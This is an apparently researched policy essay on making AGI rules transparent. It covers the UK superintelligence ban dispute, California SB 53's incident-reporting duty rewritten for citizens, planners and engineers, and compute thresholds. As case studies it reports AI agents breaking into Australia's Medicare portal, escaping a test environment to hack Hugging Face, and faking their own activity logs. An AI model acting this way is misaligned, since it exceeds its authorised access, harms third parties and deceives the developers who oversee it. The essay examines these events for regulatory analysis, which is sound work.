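# How national governments can make AGI rules transparent to the public, planners and technologists

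## What it means for AGI rules to be transparent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. National governments have begun to write rules with AGI in mind, mostly for the very capable models that already exist. Such a rule is transparent when the government has published it, the people it concerns can understand it, officials apply it as written, and anyone it affects can challenge it and get a reasoned answer. Publication is the easiest condition to meet, but it does not guarantee any of the others, as a dispute in Britain showed in the autumn of 2026.

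### A ban without a text

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a UK member of Parliament, presented a bill to prohibit the "development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI, more advanced than AGI, that could surpass people and escape their control. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government would not back the bill, though ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Two weeks later the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

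At the Labour Party conference he went much further. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence. His reasons were that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" on the transformer architecture, the design behind today's language models. He therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

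John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating English law. He said a developer may lawfully train a model on material that it owns or has a licence to use. A developer who copies other people's work without a licence may infringe copyright, but that is unlikely to be a crime, and the owners usually respond by suing. The courts have not firmly ruled even on whether such training infringes copyright. Getty Images came closest to getting a ruling when it sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, but it dropped that claim after accepting that it had no evidence of any training in the UK.

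Anyone can read the copyright statute, yet a minister and a specialist drew opposite conclusions from it about the most consequential technology in the minister's brief. On the law as Breese reports it, Buyers has the stronger argument. The rule Narayan described as a prohibition works more like a price, because the publishers and picture agencies who can enforce it can also sell permission. It also does little about a superintelligence trained in California. Nobody could point to a clause that forbids superintelligence by name, or to an authority that would stop it.

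The claim is overstated but has a reasonable basis, since general law does apply to AI and a new statute doesn't always add protection. A government that relies on existing law must still explain which laws it means and what they require. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry asked for a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new legislation will work together. They also found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", which is hard to reconcile with a ban. Narayan had changed his position by then, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

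### The terms, and the levels of rule

Most AI law to date concerns narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as sorting job applications. AGI is broader. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes it as AI that could match or exceed human performance across most cognitive domains. Legislators who try to define AGI in law arrive at competing definitions. In practice, they mostly regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and each law sets its own test for which models count. A national framework is everything a state uses to govern these models, including its institutions and any general law that applies, such as copyright.

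A framework's rules have several levels, which differ in who writes them and how binding they are. The European Union's AI Act shows how these levels relate to each other.

| Level | Who writes it | Force | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone in its scope | The Act itself |
| Regulation | A minister or agency, using a power in the statute | Binds, within the limits of that power | Delegated acts, by which the European Commission can amend parts of the Act |
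| Code of practice | Often experts, firms and officials together | Firms choose whether to sign; signing helps a firm show that it meets the statutory duty | The code for general-purpose AI models |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Voluntary, but can earn a firm a presumption that it complies | Harmonised European standards |
| Guidance | The authority that applies the rule | Does not bind; shows how the authority reads the law | Commission guidelines |

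(The vocabulary is a trap here. The EU calls the Act a "regulation", but it stands at the level of a statute.)

A single question can involve most of the stack. Suppose that a frontier model breaks into another company's servers during a test. Must the developer tell the authorities? The Act requires reports of serious incidents, but it defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, the products that people use, and not the models inside them. The Commission has counted cybersecurity breaches as reportable in a non-binding text. It has also indicated that its enforcement will focus on whether firms that signed the code follow it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, whose full title ends "If We're Lucky", makes the case for a duty to report. It argues that EU courts look at a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording, and that a literal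 reading would defeat the purpose of this one. The argument is sound, but an engineer dealing with a breach needs an answer before a court gives one.

### The rule, the model and the company

Most public talk about AI transparency concerns models and companies rather than rules. A model is transparent to the extent that outsiders can find out what went into its training and why it behaves as it does. A company is transparent if it discloses what it knows about its models and their failures. At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international guardrails. One of them, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, was that developers be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". This demands transparency from companies, but the rule itself will be unclear until officials define what counts as an incident and how quickly developers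 must report one.

A rule can also be transparent when the model it governs is not. For example, a law can clearly require developers to notify a regulator before they train a model using more than a stated amount of computing power, even if nobody, including the developer, understands how the finished model works internally.

When a rule takes its content from a company's own document, the rule is only as clear as that document. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own systems pass, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A law that told each firm to follow its own threshold would therefore mean something different at every firm.

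### Fuller's eight requirements

Lawyers had a test for the quality of rules long before AI. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, set it out in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in every available way. From the failures Fuller drew eight requirements. Rules must be:

1. general, so that they address kinds of case and not particular people;
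2. published;
3. prospective, so that they govern future conduct and not past conduct;
4. clear;
5. consistent with one another;
6. possible to obey;
7. stable enough that people can rely on them;
8. applied as written.

Fuller accepted that every real legal system falls short of at least one of his eight principles. Fast-moving AI strains some of them more than others. For example, secrecy hinders the publication of rules more than speed does, as when a state classifies its criteria.

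Clarity and stability suffer most, and improving one tends to weaken the other. With a numerical threshold, such as an amount of training compute, a developer can tell whether a rule applies to her, but the threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. A principle such as "prevent serious harm" lasts longer but gives her less guidance. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on this choice for frontier AI, finds that principles give less legal certainty and are often more expensive to enforce, but encourage firms to devise better ways of complying. The MPs' first complaint about Britain concerned clarity, since nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or where the thresholds lie.

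AI rules have been unstable so far. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a November preprint (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), collects several cases. In 2024 the US government told its agencies to notify people when AI affected them and to let them opt out; in April 2025 it removed both requirements. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. The EU postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. Some of these changes are ordinary corrections, and the MPs want regulation to become more flexible, but people cannot rely on rules that change unpredictably.

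Transparent rules must be possible to obey, a requirement that deserves more attention than it gets. Britain once favoured a copyright exception that would have let developers train on any work unless its owner opted out. According to Mondaq's *Where Are We On Copyright And AI In The UK?*, the biggest obstacle was probably the lack of robust technical means to register, monitor and enforce the opt-outs. A duty to prove that an AGI will stay under human control could face a similar problem. If no test can supply the proof, developers can comply only by not building AGI. A legislature may well want that outcome, but a transparent statute would then state that it bans building AGI.

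Whether rules are applied as written depends on staff. In an October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that the factory inspectorate of 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Implementation today looks only somewhat better. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records in which fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements in the United States could be verified as implemented.

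The remaining three are also hard to meet, but less so. A rule written in general terms may in practice apply to only a handful of firms. Rules written at five levels by five different authors will sometimes conflict. A rule that covers only future releases comes too late for a model already copied onto thousands of machines, because nobody can reliably recall the copies.

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Fuller's list describes efficiency, not morality, since a poisoner could have well-made principles too. Whether or not the objection succeeds against Fuller, it is a useful warning about AGI rules, because a total ban, a licensing scheme and a decision to leave developers mostly alone can all satisfy the eight requirements. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.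 A government that shares his view still owes firms and citizens a plain account of the laws that remain.

### Seeing and challenging

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* separates formal principles, which concern what rules are like, from procedural ones, which concern how courts and officials administer them. Fuller's list does not include a chance to argue back, but one essay in *Getting to the Rule of Law* holds that procedural safeguards are "equally indispensable". *Rule of law a basic account* includes such safeguards in its account of publicity, under which people can learn the rules, officials explain on reasonable demand how they applied them, and the people affected can argue their case.

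Gaikwad and colleagues apply this distinction to AI using two Sanskrit terms that the economist Amartya Sen used. *Niti* means formal rules and institutions, and *nyaya* means what they actually deliver to people. In the paper's terms, a rule has procedural visibility if it lets the state see which AI systems exist, who is responsible for them and how they were reviewed. It has public contestability if an affected person can use it to learn that AI played a part in a decision, dispute the decision and have it corrected. The paper offers four questions to tell them apart: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where can a person complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm? A rule that answers only the first two informs the state but doesn't help the affected person get the harm corrected.

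The researchers applied this to North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI council, five before and four after it released a roadmap in July 2026, and read 49 documents from 19 states. Notice is the telling example. The state's framework for responsible use orders agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but it also disclaims any right that a person could enforce. If an agency fails to notify a benefits claimant, she cannot use the framework to hold it to that duty. She may still have an ordinary appeal, but she is unlikely to blame an AI system she doesn't know about.

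The paper's explanation is mundane and fairly convincing. A governor acting alone can order an inventory, and existing offices can compile it, but an enforceable complaint procedure needs a legislature, staff and money. The researchers also worry about what they call "legitimacy before protection", in which inventories and roadmaps could build public trust before anyone has a remedy and lead legislators to conclude that the problem is under control. They note that they have not shown this happening.

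All of this evidence comes from one state's use of AI in its own offices, and the researchers interviewed no residents. Frontier models differ because a catastrophic failure would not take the form of a decision about one person's benefits, but the distinction still applies. A North Carolina bill, stuck in committee since 2025, would make developers report AI safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours but would create no general right for individuals to sue. This design may be defensible, since the paper itself allows that agency duties can work without private rights, and Colorado's new law has the attorney general enforce consumers' rights on their behalf. Even so, someone has to be able to act when the agency does not.

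Narayan's ban does badly on the four questions. The affected party is the copyright owner, the harm is copying, the place to complain is a civil court, and the owner can settle the matter by selling a licence. None of these answers covers a person who fears losing control of a superintelligence.

### Three audiences

Citizens, planners and technologists would each have taken something different from the minister's claim, and each would have needed something more.

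Citizens need to know what a rule forbids or requires, who is responsible for it and where to complain. Few will read a statute, so most depend on what ministers tell them about it. People who believed what Narayan said had no reason to ask their MP for a law.

Planners, the officials who budget, staff and schedule around a rule, need dates, costs and the name of the body in charge. If superintelligence is already illegal, they have nothing to plan for. If the MPs succeed, a new regulator will have powers to demand independent checks and to halt a deployment. It will be separate from the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government today, and someone will have to find the money and staff for it. One council member in North Carolina distinguished the strategic roadmap, which "has recommendations," from the budget, which "has mandates."

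Technologists, the people who build and test the models, need to know whether a rule covers a given model, what they must measure, what result is good enough and by when. Copyright law specifies none of this for superintelligence. Sobel's bill does include a definition, based on whether a system can cause serious damage to national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. However, the definition does not include the test an engineer would need to apply it.

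## Writing the same rule for citizens, planners and engineers

A statute has to be worded to hold up in court, and that wording rarely suits citizens, planners or engineers. A government can keep the statute unchanged and also publish a version of the rule for each audience. But each rewrite can change the rule's meaning slightly, so the government also has to decide which version is legally binding.

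California's duty to report serious AI incidents is a good rule to write for citizens, planners and engineers because it is short and events have already tested it. It is part of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. SB 53 is a state law, but national governments face the same drafting problem, and many will want to know when a model does serious harm inside their borders. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

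### Why legal text is hard to read

The evidence suggests that legal prose is hard to read because of its sentences, although lawyers sometimes blame the difficulty of its ideas. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with ordinary English, including film scripts, newspaper articles and academic papers, in a corpus of about 10 million words. The contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capitalisation and centre-embedded clauses. A centre-embedded clause interrupts another clause, as in "the report that the developer whose model failed sent was late". The reader has to remember "the report" until reaching its verb, "was".

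The researchers then ran an experiment in which 108 people read contract excerpts with and without these features. People, including experienced readers, recalled and understood less of the convoluted excerpts. Centre-embedding hurt recall more than any other feature did. The researchers concluded that much of the difficulty comes from the load on working memory, not from unfamiliar legal concepts. If they are right, a drafter can remove much of the difficulty by splitting sentences, without changing the content of the law.

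In a 2023 follow-up study, the same team found that lawyers, like laypeople, have more trouble with legalese. The lawyers rated plain contracts as better overall, more likely to be signed by clients and just as enforceable, SciTechDaily reports. Edward Gibson, the senior researcher, told MIT News that "the lawyers overwhelmingly always wanted plain English". *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, from Adams on Contract Drafting, calls the study misleading because of flaws in its design. Some caution is fair in any case, because lawyers' ratings of enforceability are guesses about what a court would do. Strangers will also search a statute for loopholes, which a contract between two firms doesn't face.

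Newer evidence on statutes comes from *Even laypeople use legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024), which examined 59 million words and found that laws contain complex sentence structures at much higher rates than six other genres of English. The researchers also ran two preregistered writing experiments with 286 participants. Participants used more convoluted language when writing official laws than when writing unofficial texts about equally complex ideas. It made no difference whether they wrote from scratch or in stages, which counts against the idea that legal prose gets tangled because drafters keep patching it. The researchers prefer what they call the magic spell hypothesis, which holds that convoluted wording marks a text as authoritative, much as strange wording marks a spell.

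Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* gives a more mundane explanation from the 2023 study, that lawyers copy old templates because it is quick and feels safe. Both explanations can be true. Either way, an instruction to write plainly is unlikely to be enough, since American governments have issued such instructions since Richard Nixon's presidency with little effect. A plain version of an AI rule needs its own writer and a test. The 2022 experiment offers a cheap test, in which people read the summary and then say what the rule requires without looking back at it.

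SB 53's reporting clause has some of the faults that the experiments measured. The sentence on urgent incidents is 59 words long. It requires the developer to notify "an authority" that is "appropriate", but eleven words about police and public safety agencies come between those two phrases. The definitions are a separate problem that shorter sentences would not fix. To find out what a "critical safety incident" is, a reader must look up "catastrophic risk", which depends on "frontier model", which depends on "foundation model", which depends on "artificial intelligence model".

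### What the reporting duty means

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The reporting duty applies regardless of the developer's revenue, unlike some of SB 53's other duties.

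The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- **Weights:** someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** the model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test that was meant to provoke it doesn't count.

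"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading control; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

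If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It is unclear whether this notice replaces the 15-day report or is required in addition to it, because the longer deadline is "subject to" the shorter one, so a careful company would do both. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

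### Three versions of it

A summary for citizens might read like this:

> Companies that build the most powerful AI models must tell the state if someone is hurt or killed because a model was stolen or tampered with, or because the company lost control of it. They must also report if a model causes a catastrophe, or if it deceives its own company to get around safety controls and this shows a significantly higher risk of catastrophe. The law does not require them to report most computer break-ins by AI. The company has 15 days from when it finds out about an incident to report it. If lives are in immediate danger, it has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. You can report an incident yourself on the website of the Office of Emergency Services, but you cannot use a public records request to see company reports. Only the attorney general can take a company to court under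 this law.

The sentence about break-ins is the most useful one, because readers who have seen headlines about AI agents hacking websites will assume that the law covers such break-ins unless told otherwise. A lawyer would probably cut that sentence because the statute contains nothing like it.

California's official texts explain less. The digest at the top of the enacted bill, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, describes a mechanism "to report, as prescribed, a critical safety incident, as defined". This is accurate but useless to anyone who doesn't already know the definition. The reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, opens with the legislature's hopes for medicine and wildfire prevention and links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially. It doesn't define an incident or give the deadlines, and it refers readers to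 the full bill.

For planners the same rule becomes a timetable:

| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of discovering imminent danger to life | Developer | Tells the police or another appropriate authority |
| Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Developer | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services; may amend the report later |
| After a report arrives (no deadline) | Office of Emergency Services | Must review developers' reports; may review those from the public |
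| After a report arrives (optional) | The Office or the attorney general | May pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies |
| Every year from 1 January 2027 | Office of Emergency Services | Sends the legislature and governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed |

This layout shows a gap in the rule, which gives the developer a deadline of days or hours but sets none for the office that receives the report. An official therefore can't learn from the Act how many analysts to hire or whether any of them should work at weekends.

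For engineers the rule becomes a set of data fields and yes/no conditions. The Act requires the reporting form to have at least four fields: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The duty itself reduces to a few lines of logic:

```
reportable = frontier_model AND (
      (weights_breached AND injury)
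   OR catastrophe
   OR (control_lost AND injury)
   OR (deceived_developer AND NOT provoked_by_test
       AND higher_catastrophic_risk) )

if reportable:
    report to the Office by: incident_discovered + 15 days
if reportable AND imminent_danger:
    tell an appropriate authority by: danger_discovered + 24 hours
```

Each name stands for a yes/no question, and the questions differ in how an engineer could answer them:

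| Condition | What settles it |
|---|---|
| `frontier_model` | Compute records, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| `weights_breached` | Access logs |
| `injury` | Facts from outside the company |
| `catastrophe` | Casualty and damage figures, plus a judgement about human oversight |
| `control_lost` | Judgement; the Act does not define loss of control |
| `deceived_developer` | Logs of the model's actions, plus a judgement about what they show |
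| `provoked_by_test` | The design of the test |
| `higher_catastrophic_risk` | Judgement about whether the increase is material |
| `imminent_danger` | Judgement, made quickly |

Writing the rule out like this exposes two flaws that are easy to miss in the prose. First, both deadlines run from discovery, but the date of discovery is not one of the four required fields. Unless the portal asks for it, an official who reads a report can't tell whether it arrived on time. Second, three of the Act's definitions treat an incident as an event or a harm, but the one for deception defines it as "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques". A model is not an event with a date, so one that deceives its developer every day for a month could count as one incident or thirty.

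A government can put such versions in one document. *Trust but Verify* does this for its readers. Its opening part explains SB 53 in general terms, the introduction to each later chapter gives that chapter's argument, and the full chapters serve the officials who must make the law work. This layout helps keep the versions consistent, since a reader who doubts the short account can check it against the long one a few pages later.

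### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent found that it could run commands on the Medicare statistics server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server.

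OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* cites the Australian deputy prime minister as saying that the portal held aggregated statistics. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, about it on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

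If SB 53 had applied to this event, OpenAI would almost certainly not have had to report it. We assume that the agent ran on a frontier model, which is likely, and consider the four kinds of incident in turn.

The weights condition isn't met because the agent got into a stranger's server, and nobody tampered with OpenAI's weights. The agent's conduct resembles the unsupervised cyberattack in the definition of catastrophe, but nothing suggests anything near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent for a time, but the loss of control would have to cause death or bodily injury to count.

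The remaining condition is deception, the only one that requires no harm. It is not met, because the Act covers deception of the developer. The agent got round the Australian server's restrictions, but no published evidence shows that it hid anything from OpenAI. The company took weeks to notice the breach, which does not prove that the agent concealed it. If the logs showed that the agent had disguised its actions from OpenAI's monitors, the condition could be met. The exception would not apply even if the agent was in training or under evaluation, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and a question about medical spending is not such a test.

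California officials have read the law narrowly in a more serious case. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A deputy director of the emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month, investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is much closer to deceiving the developer than anything in the Medicare case. The office still told Mission Local afterwards that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is true, but it doesn't explain which condition the Hugging Face hack failed to meet. If the office went through the conditions one by one, outsiders could check its reasoning and engineers could apply it to the next case.

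Lawmakers created this gap deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they amended the bill so that certain kinds of incident count only if they result in harm. This limit is defensible, because a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small office with paperwork, and engineers might argue endlessly over what counts as near. But it also means the state learns of a dangerous pattern only after someone gets hurt, unless the pattern involves deception.

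If the breach had been reportable, though, the report would have been due by 27 August, counting from 12 August, and OpenAI's email of 10 September would have been two weeks late. Because the deadline runs from discovery, the 54 days between the breach and that internal record would not have counted, and a developer that never examined its logs might never face a deadline.

OpenAI has since asked California to amend the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would partly fix the discovery problem. It would probably cover the Medicare breach too, though a company might argue that program files and aggregated statistics are not confidential enough. But a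 duty to monitor does not by itself require developers to report what they find, so an amendment would have to link monitoring to reporting.

Even a timely report under SB 53 would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. The 15-day report goes to the California government, and the bodies that the Act lets the state share it with are all American. The Act also doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. A national government that copies the rule should decide whether it wants reports of harm that its own companies do abroad, harm that foreign companies do at home, or both.

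The Australian records also show why the planners' version of the rule matters. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator to learn of the breach. OpenAI was slow to send the warning, but Australia also had no procedure setting out whom a developer should call or whom the person who opened the email should alert.

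### Rules as code

The lines of logic above are a small example of rules as code, the practice of publishing law in a form that software can process. The term covers two different practices. One is markup, which labels the parts of a legal text, such as sections, definitions and dates of amendment, so that a program can find them. Akoma Ntoso, an international standard for legal documents, works this way, and Brazil has a similar scheme for its own laws. Markup would let a company's software detect that California had changed the definition of a frontier model, but it would not let the software determine whether a given model meets that definition.

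The other is executable code, which does work out the answer. Lawyers and programmers go through a provision together and list its conditions, the links between them and the exceptions. They write these as a program and run it on invented cases whose answers the lawyers already know. If the program's answer differs from the lawyers', either one of the answers is wrong or the rule is ambiguous. The government can then publish the program so that companies and public services can build on the same logic instead of each writing their own.

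Pilots have worked best on rules about money and eligibility. In 2018, a New Zealand government team tried the method on existing laws, including a rebate scheme for local property taxes. It found that laws are hard to encode if they weren't written with code in mind, and recommended that policy staff, drafters and programmers work together from the start. New South Wales published its 2020 regulation on raffles and other community games both as legal text and as code, with an online questionnaire that helps organisers find out which rules apply to them. In France, researchers who rewrote the family benefit rules in Catala, a programming language made for statutes, found an error in the state's benefit calculator.

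These rules suit code because most of their conditions are facts already on file, such as income, age or the value of a prize. SB 53 suits it only in part. A program can check a training run against the threshold of 10^26 operations, if the records are honest, and can count 15 days, but it can't decide whether oversight was "meaningful" or an increase in risk "material".

"Reasonable" is the standard example of such a term. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. A program can check that a developer chose a schedule, put it in writing and kept to it. But whether a six-month schedule is reasonable depends on how fast the developer's models are improving, what the last summary contained and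 what other developers do. The legislature could not know these things in 2025, so it left the question to whoever applies the law later. H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law. His example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which clearly applies to a car but less clearly to roller skates.

A programmer who meets an open term can replace it with a number, such as "no more than four months", which makes the program run but also makes new law that nobody voted for. Or she can have the program stop, put the question to a named person and record the answer with reasons. Stopping is the honest choice, and many cases can be decided without reaching the open term. On the reported facts, the Medicare breach fails each of the four branches on something fairly concrete: no injury, no damage on the required scale, no deception of OpenAI. A program could return "not reportable" without anyone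 having to decide what "material" means. For the Hugging Face hack, with its faked logs, the program would probably get as far as `higher_catastrophic_risk` and stop there. Code of this kind can handle the easy cases and identify the exact question that decides a hard one, but a person has to answer that question.

### When the versions differ

Summaries of SB 53 already differ from the statute. McGuireWoods describes a duty to report to the emergency office and then gives both deadlines in one sentence, so a reader would naturally send the 24-hour notice to that office too. Under the Act, that notice goes to whichever authority suits the danger. A compliance officer relying on the summary might fill in a web form and never call the police. Mission Local describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. The Act excludes incidents during evaluations only if they involve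 deception that the test was designed to provoke. A death caused by loss of control during an evaluation would be reportable.

Both summaries are careful and mostly right, and an official summary would contain the same kinds of mistakes. Even a good writer putting "materially increased" into plain English must choose between "higher", "significantly higher" and "much higher", and each sets a different threshold.

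When a summary and the statute conflict, the statute should prevail, because the legislature voted only on the statute. If the summary could override it, the people who edit government web pages could change the law, and companies would soon lobby them. But hardly anyone reads the statute. A state that invites people to rely on a summary and then fines them for doing so has in effect published one rule and enforced another, which is one of the failures on Fuller's list.

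To meet that objection, the statute should define the duty but give a defence against penalties to anyone who relied reasonably and in good faith on an official summary. Similarly, SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk excludes statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A start-up that had just crossed the compute threshold might qualify for the defence, but a large developer with its own lawyers seldom would, because it would struggle to show that it had never read the Act. A summary that overstates a duty must not expose anyone to a fine that the statute doesn't authorise.

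Engineers have a stronger claim to a binding version, because a company may build its incident process directly on the published conditions. A legislature could give them one by passing a table of the conditions as a schedule to an Act. Welsh statutes already have English and Welsh texts of equal standing, which works because the legislature passes both and courts read them together. Until a legislature passes the table, the table and any code built on it are guidance, and the government should label them as such, number each edition and publish the invented cases it used to test them.

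It should also give people a way to report a mismatch, and log each correction with its date. If the log shows that the summary reflects what lawmakers meant but the statute does not, the legislature should amend the statute, because correcting the summary would leave the wrong rule in force.

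## Deciding which AI systems a rule covers

California's reporting rule applies only to incidents that involve a frontier model. For any other incident, its provisions on injuries, deception and deadlines don't apply. Lawmakers can decide which models a rule covers by how much computation was used to train them, what they can do, how large their developers are, or how people use them. The EU and California both combine several of these tests.

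### Counting operations

Both start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users.

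California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and has no such flexibility. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the law's most significant duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are companies that cross the threshold and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

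Lawmakers first enacted these thresholds in 2024 for the EU and 2025 for California, and both laws provide for changing them. The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. A developer near either threshold should check the current text.

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

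compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

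Suppose that a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three times the EU threshold but only about a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but this model would not make it a frontier developer in California. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26. A compute test is valuable because engineers can do this calculation before training begins, when they can still change the plan.

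The formula is harder to apply to models that use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate should use the smaller count, because unused parameters add no computation, and it comes to 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU line. A regulator who used the total count would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was six times over the line. The formula also leaves out much of the later training, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts. SB 53 and the EU Act both count the compute used in later training, so the developer has to add it.

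### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train will take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. By then a developer could match the model California's lawmakers had in mind with about a ninth of the compute that triggers the law. In the third year, the compute needed would fall below the EU threshold too.

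Nobody knows the rate precisely. In 2024 Ho and colleagues, in a study with the research group Epoch AI called *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is a little less than tripling each year. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, which makes a large difference:

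| Halving time | Compute needed after two years to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 |

The later model is still well above the EU line at the slow end of the range and well below it at the fast end. The uncertainty is wider than this range, because the study measured how well models predict text, and a model's skill at hacking or biology may improve at a different rate. The study's data also ended before developers began to rely heavily on training models to reason through problems.

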